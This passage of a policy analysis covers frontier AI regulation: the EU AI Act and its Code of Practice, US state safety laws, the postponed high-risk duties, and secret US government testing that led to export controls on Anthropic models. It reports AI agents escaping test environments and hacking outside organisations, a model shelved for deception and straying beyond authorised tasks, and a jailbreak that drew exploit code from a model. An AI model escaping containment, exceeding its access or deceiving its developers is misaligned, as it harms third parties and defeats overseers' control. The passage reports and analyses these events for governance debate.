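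The assumptions about regulators, E and F, are the hardest to reconcile. Finding a flaw in someone else's safety argument is usually easier than writing a good rule, so F is plausible. But a reviewer still needs some idea of what a good argument contains. A regulator also has to repeat the review for every developer and every major model, whereas it can write a rule once and apply it many times. Supervision by principle may therefore suit a well-staffed regulator but overwhelm a small one.

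The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, regulates frontier models in the EU. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* judges that it has far too few resources for its mandate, and notes that the Commission team enforcing the EU's law on online platforms had more staff and years of experience in competition cases. Schuett and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their proposal to start with broad principles also includes hiring people with the expertise to apply them. They call for governments to build up this expertise urgently, and even suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices.

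Assumption G was written with "only a handful" of rich companies in mind. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by late August 2026 the Commission had sent its first information requests under the AI Act to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some of those companies will find vague duties much more expensive than OpenAI does.

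### The EU's broad duties and its Code of Practice

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
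- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The word "adequate" is as open-ended here as in the EU's law on helmets. Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols, but no harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models and the Commission has not asked for one.

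The Code of Practice fills part of this gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter is for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

The Code's safety chapter turns the four duties in Article 55 into ten commitments. A company that signs must write a safety and security framework, look for systemic risks in each model, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model. It must always consider risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, hacking, and harmful manipulation. The Code is much more specific about procedure than the Act, but it sets no common threshold for acceptable risk and leaves each company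 to define its own.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such a company must report its own measures and show how they meet the legal duties, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite them to sign each new version.

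### Relying on the Code and being presumed to comply

The Act distinguishes signing the Code from meeting a harmonised standard, though companies and commentators sometimes treat the two as having the same effect. Article 55(2) allows providers of models with systemic risk to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". It grants the presumption of conformity to providers that comply with a harmonised standard, to the extent that the standard covers the duties in question. Article 53(4) makes the same distinction for the duties of all general-purpose model providers.

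The preamble to the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, confirms that the codes have "limited legal effect" and, in particular, cannot grant a presumption of conformity (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the legal duties and publishes its conclusion.

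A developer that follows the Code therefore lacks the protection that a helmet maker gets from meeting EN 1078. Following the Code is good evidence in the developer's favour, but the Commission can weigh it against everything else it knows and still decide that the developer did not meet its obligations.

In practice, the difference may be small for a company that fully follows the Code. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and has promised to focus on whether signatories follow it. It would find it awkward to defend in court a fine against a company for following a document it had endorsed. The difference matters more when a model has a novel capability that the Code's drafters did not foresee. A presumption might protect the developer until someone revised the standard, whereas the Commission can immediately ask a signatory why it did not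 do more. That flexibility is useful during the interim, but it means that signing does not give a developer certainty that it complies.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and restrict a model's access to the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises providers to check which of their models qualify for a longer transition, because the Act gives extra time for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the help the AI Office will have, including a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers.

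### Three states and the developers' own frameworks

Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In its framework, a developer must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must also cover safeguards, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

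The developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, while the EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After the governor signed it in December 2025, the state amended it to follow California's law more closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has adopted the same basic duty to publish a framework and follow it.

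These laws fit Schuett and colleagues' advice on what to specify. They are precise about reporting and leave the content of a safety framework largely to the developer. They are much weaker on supervision. California can penalise a developer for breaking its framework or making misleading statements about it, but the law does not let officials reject a framework for requiring too little. The European Commission can at least conclude that a provider's measures do not satisfy Article 55.

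### When developers loosen their own standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, criticises this arrangement because developers set their own standards and can later loosen them. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In November, more than a thousand people signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

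Schuett and colleagues had listed the promise to pause as one of four typical parts of such a policy. A developer could reasonably drop it, because if one developer stops while its rivals continue, a less careful company may release the same dangerous model a few months later. But this reasoning applies to every developer, so none can be relied on to stop by itself, and only a rule that binds them all would solve the problem.

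California's law would not have prevented the change. A developer that materially alters its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission. The law may even encourage companies to word their frameworks cautiously and make fewer promises, because the state can fine them for breaking the ones they make.

A legal minimum would help. Schuett and colleagues suggested that legislators could copy the Seoul commitment into law. If legislators had done so, a developer could have changed the rest of its framework but would still have had to hold back a model whose risks it could not reduce to its own threshold. The developer could still have raised that threshold, so a regulator would need the power to reject it and some basis for doing so.

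The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI, which in September 2026 shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

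This was an expensive decision in a very competitive market, and OpenAI made it without an order from any official. It shows that a company's own standard can stop a release. The implications for laws that rely on such standards are less clear, because OpenAI chose the test and judged the result itself. When it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, outsiders had no agreed pass mark for checking whether the new model was good enough. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview was also voluntary, and the public could not have predicted either company's decision in 2026 by reading a law.

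### The Commission's first cases

The EU may soon test its broad duties on OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, after an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) escaped from its testing environment. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

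Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found that either company broke the law.

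The first obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Under Recital 25, the Act should not apply to product-oriented research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the resulting dispute, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

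An unnamed Commission official accepted that the office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as OpenAI's did by affecting Hugging Face's customers there. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg it could also be argued that the incidents were a failure to assess risks during internal research.

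The comparison with a virus explains why the EU would want to act, but it does little to answer Scannell. The limit in the recital depends on when a company puts a model on the market or into service, and breaking into someone else's computer does not seem to be either. The argument about risk assessment looks somewhat stronger because both companies already had other models on the EU market and had signed the Code's safety chapter. The Commission could ask whether the frameworks they wrote under the Code dealt properly with containment. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act excludes. California's law avoids much of this argument by requiring frameworks to cover internal use.

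A harmonised standard would not settle the dispute over the exemption, because a standard cannot change which activities a law covers. If the Commission wins that dispute, the lack of a standard will matter more, because the Commission will have to show that the companies' precautions were inadequate when no document defines adequate containment.

These cases may be fairly easy on that point. An agent that breaks out of a test and hacks a stranger has failed on almost any reading of "adequate", and a list of detailed rules written in 2024 might well have left out such escapes. Scannell similarly argued that the Act itself was not written with such escapes in mind. A model like Mythos Preview would be a harder case if its developer offered it to everyone with safeguards that experts disagreed about. The Commission would then have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate before anyone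 had suffered harm, and the developer could object that nobody had told it what "adequate" meant.

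## Postponing legal duties until standards are ready

A developer that cannot find out what "adequate" means may ask why the duty has already started. Many companies in Europe asked this about another part of the AI Act, its duties on "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems used where a mistake can seriously harm someone, such as in sorting job applications, scoring exams or assisting in surgery. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, shortly before the first of them would have begun.

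### The case for waiting

Supporters of postponement argue that a duty nobody knows how to meet costs money without making anyone safer. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. A company that sells software for sorting CVs would have to guess what that means, pay for tests, and perhaps pay again if a later standard required different ones. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a technology trade association, reports that standards, official guidance and, in several countries, enforcement authorities were still missing in February 2026. Without these, the association argued, "compliance is not realistically possible".

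Another argument for delay is that vague duties favour companies with large legal departments. Start-ups and small businesses were among those asking for more time. Daniel Abbou, president of the European AI Forum, which speaks for AI start-ups, said a delay would let companies "integrate standards before sanctions take effect". SMEunited, a small-business association, wanted lawmakers to link the start of the duties to standards and guidance, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026).

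The evidence for this second argument is mixed. When the European Commission consulted small firms, they asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. The largest companies wanted the delay too. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called it "the bare minimum". These companies were evidently willing to give up any advantage that vague duties gave them over smaller rivals.

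Early duties may also make poor methods hard to replace. Developers who must prove something before good tests exist will use whatever tests are available, build their products and contracts around them, and then resist changing them. CCIA Europe made a related argument when it asked the EU to postpone the duty to mark AI-generated text "until effective technical solutions exist". Legislators refused, and the duty now covers text as well as images, audio and video.

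Some governments wanted to freeze parts of the Act until standards were available, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. In comments to the Council of the EU, Denmark wrote that a "targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main objective". It also objected to delaying official guidance, which companies would need in order to use the extra time well.

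### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can steer it fairly easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to choose a direction. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

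Postponement gives regulators time to learn how hiring software goes wrong and how to test it. They should know more by the end of 2027, but employers will also have bought more of the software by then.

The AI Act makes this drawback worse because it exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of an existing product, so a company that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design after the duties begin. The Act already had this exemption, but postponing the duties moved the cut-off date, so more products qualify. Many software products will probably lose the exemption eventually because companies update them often, though this depends on which changes count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

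Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct once they knew more, rather than simply wait. By that test, the EU would have done better to combine its delay with a deadline for every existing system to comply.

### A floating start date or a fixed one

The AI Act originally set two start dates for high-risk duties. Duties for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit, would begin on 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I would begin a year later.

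On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to make both dates depend on when companies had enough support to comply. The Commission would decide when that was, and the support could be harmonised standards, its own guidelines, or common specifications (binding technical requirements that the Commission can adopt if standards fail to appear). The duties would begin six months after that decision for the sensitive uses and twelve months after it for products. If the Commission did not decide in time, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

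Many companies that wanted a delay disliked this version. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the mechanism "complex and arbitrary" and says six months is too short. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* says businesses would face "a moving target", because the Commission could choose when the countdown starts. Industry opinion varied, however. Niestadt reports that two telecommunications associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the duties to begin a year after the standards were in place.

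The Council, which represents the member states, backed fixed dates on 13 March 2026. Five days later the Parliament's two lead committees did the same, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. BSA, a software trade association, joined other business groups in welcoming this agreement. Negotiators settled the remaining differences in May. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, the Council approved it on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July.

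The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the Commission's two latest dates the actual start dates, a delay of 16 months for the sensitive uses and 12 months for products. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties were due to begin.

The Commission had not carried out an impact assessment. It wrote in the memorandum to its proposal, reproduced in the Estonian Government Office's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Within four months, both the Council and the parliamentary committees had chosen a different option from the Commission's.

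### Incentives for the people who write standards

Companies that must follow a standard often have staff on the committee that writes it. Under the Commission's proposal, a company that wanted to postpone its duties would have had a reason to slow the committee down. For the sensitive uses, each month of delay could have postponed the duties by another month, until about June 2027, six months before the latest start date. The Commission could have limited this by deciding that its own guidelines were enough. The proposal would also have let a committee take more time to write a good standard without making companies comply before it was ready.

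If the law sets a fixed date, the duties begin even if the standard isn't ready, and no company can then claim the presumption of conformity. This gives companies a good reason to help finish the standard on time. It also gives them a reason to settle for whatever they can agree on by then, which may mean leaving out the numerical limits that are hardest to negotiate. If the committee finishes early, the public still isn't protected any sooner.

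The two designs might not have differed much in timing. In January 2026 CADE reported that several standards were expected only by April 2027. If the Commission had confirmed in April 2027 that they were sufficient, the duties for sensitive uses would have begun in October 2027, two months before the fixed date. Legislators therefore gained predictability with little delay, unless the Commission would have relied on guidelines much sooner.

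But a fixed date affects behaviour only if people expect it to hold. The EU had just postponed one, partly because standards were late, so a committee member might reasonably expect another postponement. Members could then still gain from working slowly, with no final date to limit the gain. The Commission has been preparing non-binding guidelines as a fallback, partly to reduce pressure for another delay. The threat of common specifications would probably do more to hurry a slow committee, since its members would lose control of the content.

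### The duties that kept their dates

The regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of the companies that supply and use them. Most of the rest of the Act kept its timetable.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on eight practices, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
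| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| High-risk duties for sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

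### Who pays for the delay

People whose applications go through high-risk systems wait longest for protection. When the European Commission announced its plan, Euronews (2025) gave examples of such systems: AI that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams and assesses loan applications. People wrongly rejected by these systems can still use other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination. But the Commission's web page *AI Act* describes existing legislation as "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring".

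The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, as did the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which called the whole package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Without an impact assessment, legislators had no comparable estimate of what applicants, pupils and borrowers would lose from the change.

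The objection is strongest for duties that don't depend on a technical standard. Under Article 26 of the Act, an organisation that uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. An employer does not need an agreed test of accuracy to tell applicants that software is sorting their CVs. The EU postponed this duty along with the technical ones, although the argument that nobody knew how to comply hardly applies to it. Legislators could have started the simpler duties in August 2026 and delayed only those that companies needed standards to meet.

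Postponement also puts firms that prepared early at a disadvantage. The old date remained law until the last week of July, so careful firms had to assume it would hold. Their competitors can now sell similar systems for another 16 months without the same expense. The early firms will still need most of their preparation later, and some customers may value it now. But they have learned that waiting was cheaper, and they may prepare less promptly for the next deadline.

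The next deadline could also be postponed. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published only one of the planned harmonised standards. In the preamble to the regulation, legislators called on the Commission to have support for companies ready in time "to avoid further delays", but they did not say what should happen if it isn't ready.

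### More time for the same law

Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, also criticises the postponement. Raposo thinks the Act's main faults lie in its design, which new dates cannot fix. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, September 2026), Raposo concludes that the amendment "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain".

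One of these faults is that the planned standards have to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, and a standard that suits one may be nearly meaningless in another. Another is the shortage of notified bodies qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once. The amendment lets a single body do the combined assessment, but this helps only if enough qualified bodies exist. Raposo also disputes the claim that delay helps small firms, arguing that uncertainty favours companies with enough "lawyers, money and time" to deal with it, and that a delay that leaves the law unclear prolongs their advantage.

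Raposo's point about notified bodies is convincing, because moving the deadline does not add trained assessors. The point about standards is a little too pessimistic, because the committees have continued to work and even an imperfect general standard would give companies more guidance than the word "appropriate". A supporter of postponement could also reply that nobody expected a delay to fix the law by itself. DIGITALEUROPE presented the pause as a chance for "real simplification", and CCIA Europe complained that legislators had rejected several simplifications. This is also why civil society groups distrust the pause, since companies can use the extra time to argue for weaker duties as well as to prepare for the existing ones.

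### Capabilities that no planned standard covers

Waiting for a standard makes sense only if someone is writing one. That is true of the high-risk duties but not of hacking ability like Mythos Preview's, since the Commission has requested no standards for general-purpose models. A duty that waited for such a standard would have no start date. Legislators could set a latest date, as the Commission proposed for high-risk systems, but developers would still have no test to use on that date.

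The EU did not wait for standards before banning a new capability that it found clearly harmful. "Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images, became widespread after the EU adopted the AI Act, and legislators banned them in the same regulation that postponed the high-risk duties. The ban also covers general image generators if they foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and their providers lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. No harmonised standard defines this phrase. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Providers had less than five months between the signing of the regulation and the start of the ban.

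A provider could object to this ban as industry objected to the high-risk duties, since it also has to guess how much is enough to comply. Legislators accepted that uncertainty because the harm was serious and easy to recognise. Even Raposo calls the ban "a good rule". A similar ban on hacking ability would be harder to write because defenders need that ability too.

The regulation makes some provision for technologies that its drafters could not foresee. A new annex lists the types of AI system that a notified body can apply to assess, and the last is "other emerging AI technologies", including AI agents. A body designated for this category will be allowed to assess agents, but it will still need criteria for deciding whether they pass.

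## Government testing before release without published criteria

The EU still lacks criteria for judging AI agents. US officials have worked on criteria for one capability, hacking, but keep them secret. They test new models and decide case by case how to respond to the results. In June 2026 their interventions took Anthropic's newest models off the market and delayed the wide release of OpenAI's by nearly two weeks.

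### Why officials want discretion

According to DW, US officials worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could exploit the software flaws that advanced models find. That is a reason to examine a model before hostile governments can use it, and to involve intelligence agencies, because they know which attacks work on well-defended targets and can't share that knowledge with a standards committee.

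Adversaries would also learn from published hacking tests which attacks American officials fear most. This justifies hiding the test tasks, but it is a weaker reason to hide the pass mark or the procedure, because officials could publish the success rate that worries them without describing the networks they use to measure it.

Discretion also lets the government act quickly. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in a single evening, while notice-and-comment rule-making can easily take longer than the few months in which AI hacking ability doubles. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security" (S&P Global, 2026).

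### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a way of testing frontier models for hacking ability. The testing provisions do not cover other dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

The agencies had to develop a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

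Participation under the order is voluntary for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The order sets no criteria for choosing them, although it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need covered models for defence. The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer.

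The order gives the NSA no power to stop the release of a model it finds alarming. Section 3(c) states that the testing provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order does not bar such requirements either, although a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it does. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

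The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary system could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to participate, if the agencies define the category too narrowly, or if the review is too short. It also notes that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

### The unpublished framework

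On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the agencies had finished the framework and that companies would attend a meeting about it the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House also refused to disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

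Large developers saw a preview of the AI review framework, but most open-source developers did not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of groups from the left and right that wants the White House to publish it. Their case is strong even for people who care little about transparency, because a company that has read the rules can prepare for a review that its smaller rivals know nothing about.

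In mid-October the framework was still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that the unknowns included which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office had declined to produce the key documents despite the agreement.

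### Anthropic's 18 days under export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (Reuters, in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

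At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It forbade the company to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even within the country. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

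Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such "is informed" letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this letter as unprecedented.

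The letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, but gave no technical evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that officials had described their evidence only orally and believed somebody had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards.

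Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and writing code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, the ban did not keep that ability from Chinese intelligence.

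Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in finding the problem small. Officials could reasonably have taken a narrow jailbreak as a sign that a broader one would follow, since Anthropic itself expects someone to find one eventually. But the officials published no results to support that view. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

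The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The company had also promised officials early access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but he did not publish a test that the model had passed.

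Anthropic conceded that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure. The proposal did not specify a score at which a government should withdraw a model, so officials would still have had to choose one.

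### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology raised concerns. The government asked the company to release the model to a small group of customers first, so that US intelligence agencies could look for threats before hostile governments and criminals had access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

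Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, and that the government had approved each one. OpenAI described this more mildly, saying it had "shared" the participants with the government. The company complied with the request but objected to making such a process "the long-term default".

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company then released the model widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. No known legal order required the delay. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted."

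### Is this a licensing scheme?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised developers for setting their own standards, thinks the two interventions created a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for replacing it with a federal law that sets mandatory standards.

"Licensing" is literally accurate in Anthropic's case, because the company needed a licence to serve foreign nationals and in practice couldn't serve anyone without one. OpenAI formally needed no licence, but it received its request within two weeks of Anthropic's ban, so it had good reason to think that refusing would have serious consequences. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the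 government had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

The word "scheme" fits less well. A licensing scheme covers every company in a defined category, and each company can apply, learn what it has to prove and get a decision. The letter bound one company, the request concerned another, and neither set a rule for Google or Meta. Anthropic's restrictions also came after release, while a licence normally comes before it.

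Government testing without published criteria is better described as an informal veto. A developer may release a model without asking, but officials can make it withdraw the model afterwards. This can be worse for the developer than licensing, because a licence gives its holder some protection. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 and reportedly received its approval, but had to withdraw the model three days after launch.

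The administration acted this way partly because it had limited legal powers. Just Security pointed out that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department might have no option except one-off private orders.

### Secret discoveries and secret criteria

Confidential dealings between developers and a government are easier to defend when they protect a dangerous discovery. Suppose an unreleased model found a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Publishing the method would show attackers how to exploit it, and operators of vulnerable systems would need time to replace them. The developer could reasonably tell the government first. The public could still learn that a problem existed and which standards avoided it, and a second competent body, such as an allied government's cybersecurity agency, could check the evidence in private.

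The discovery of a weakness would do much less to justify secret criteria, because officials could withhold the discovery and still publish the rules for handling one. Executive Order 14409 would not require the developer to report the weakness, so the developer might tell its customers first or tell nobody.

### The judge of its own benchmark

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for giving the NSA director authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it. If the benchmark is faulty, no independent expert would be able to notice. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's assessments. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation also wants the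 government to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The FAA also writes special conditions and then decides whether an aircraft meets them, so the objection to one agency doing both jobs needs some refining. The combination is tolerable at the FAA because manufacturers, pilots and rival regulators can read the condition and complain if it makes no sense. At the NSA, both the benchmark and the judgement are classified, so almost nobody can find a mistake. An outside assessor with security clearance would help even if the benchmark stayed secret.

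When the government doesn't publish its testing criteria, outsiders also can't rule out bad motives. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Some people suspected that the June ban was a punishment. The officials may have been worried only about hacking, but they couldn't prove it without published criteria.

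Members of both parties in Congress complained. Four House members asked Lutnick which tests he had based his decision on, whether other models had the same capability, and what would persuade him to lift the controls (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

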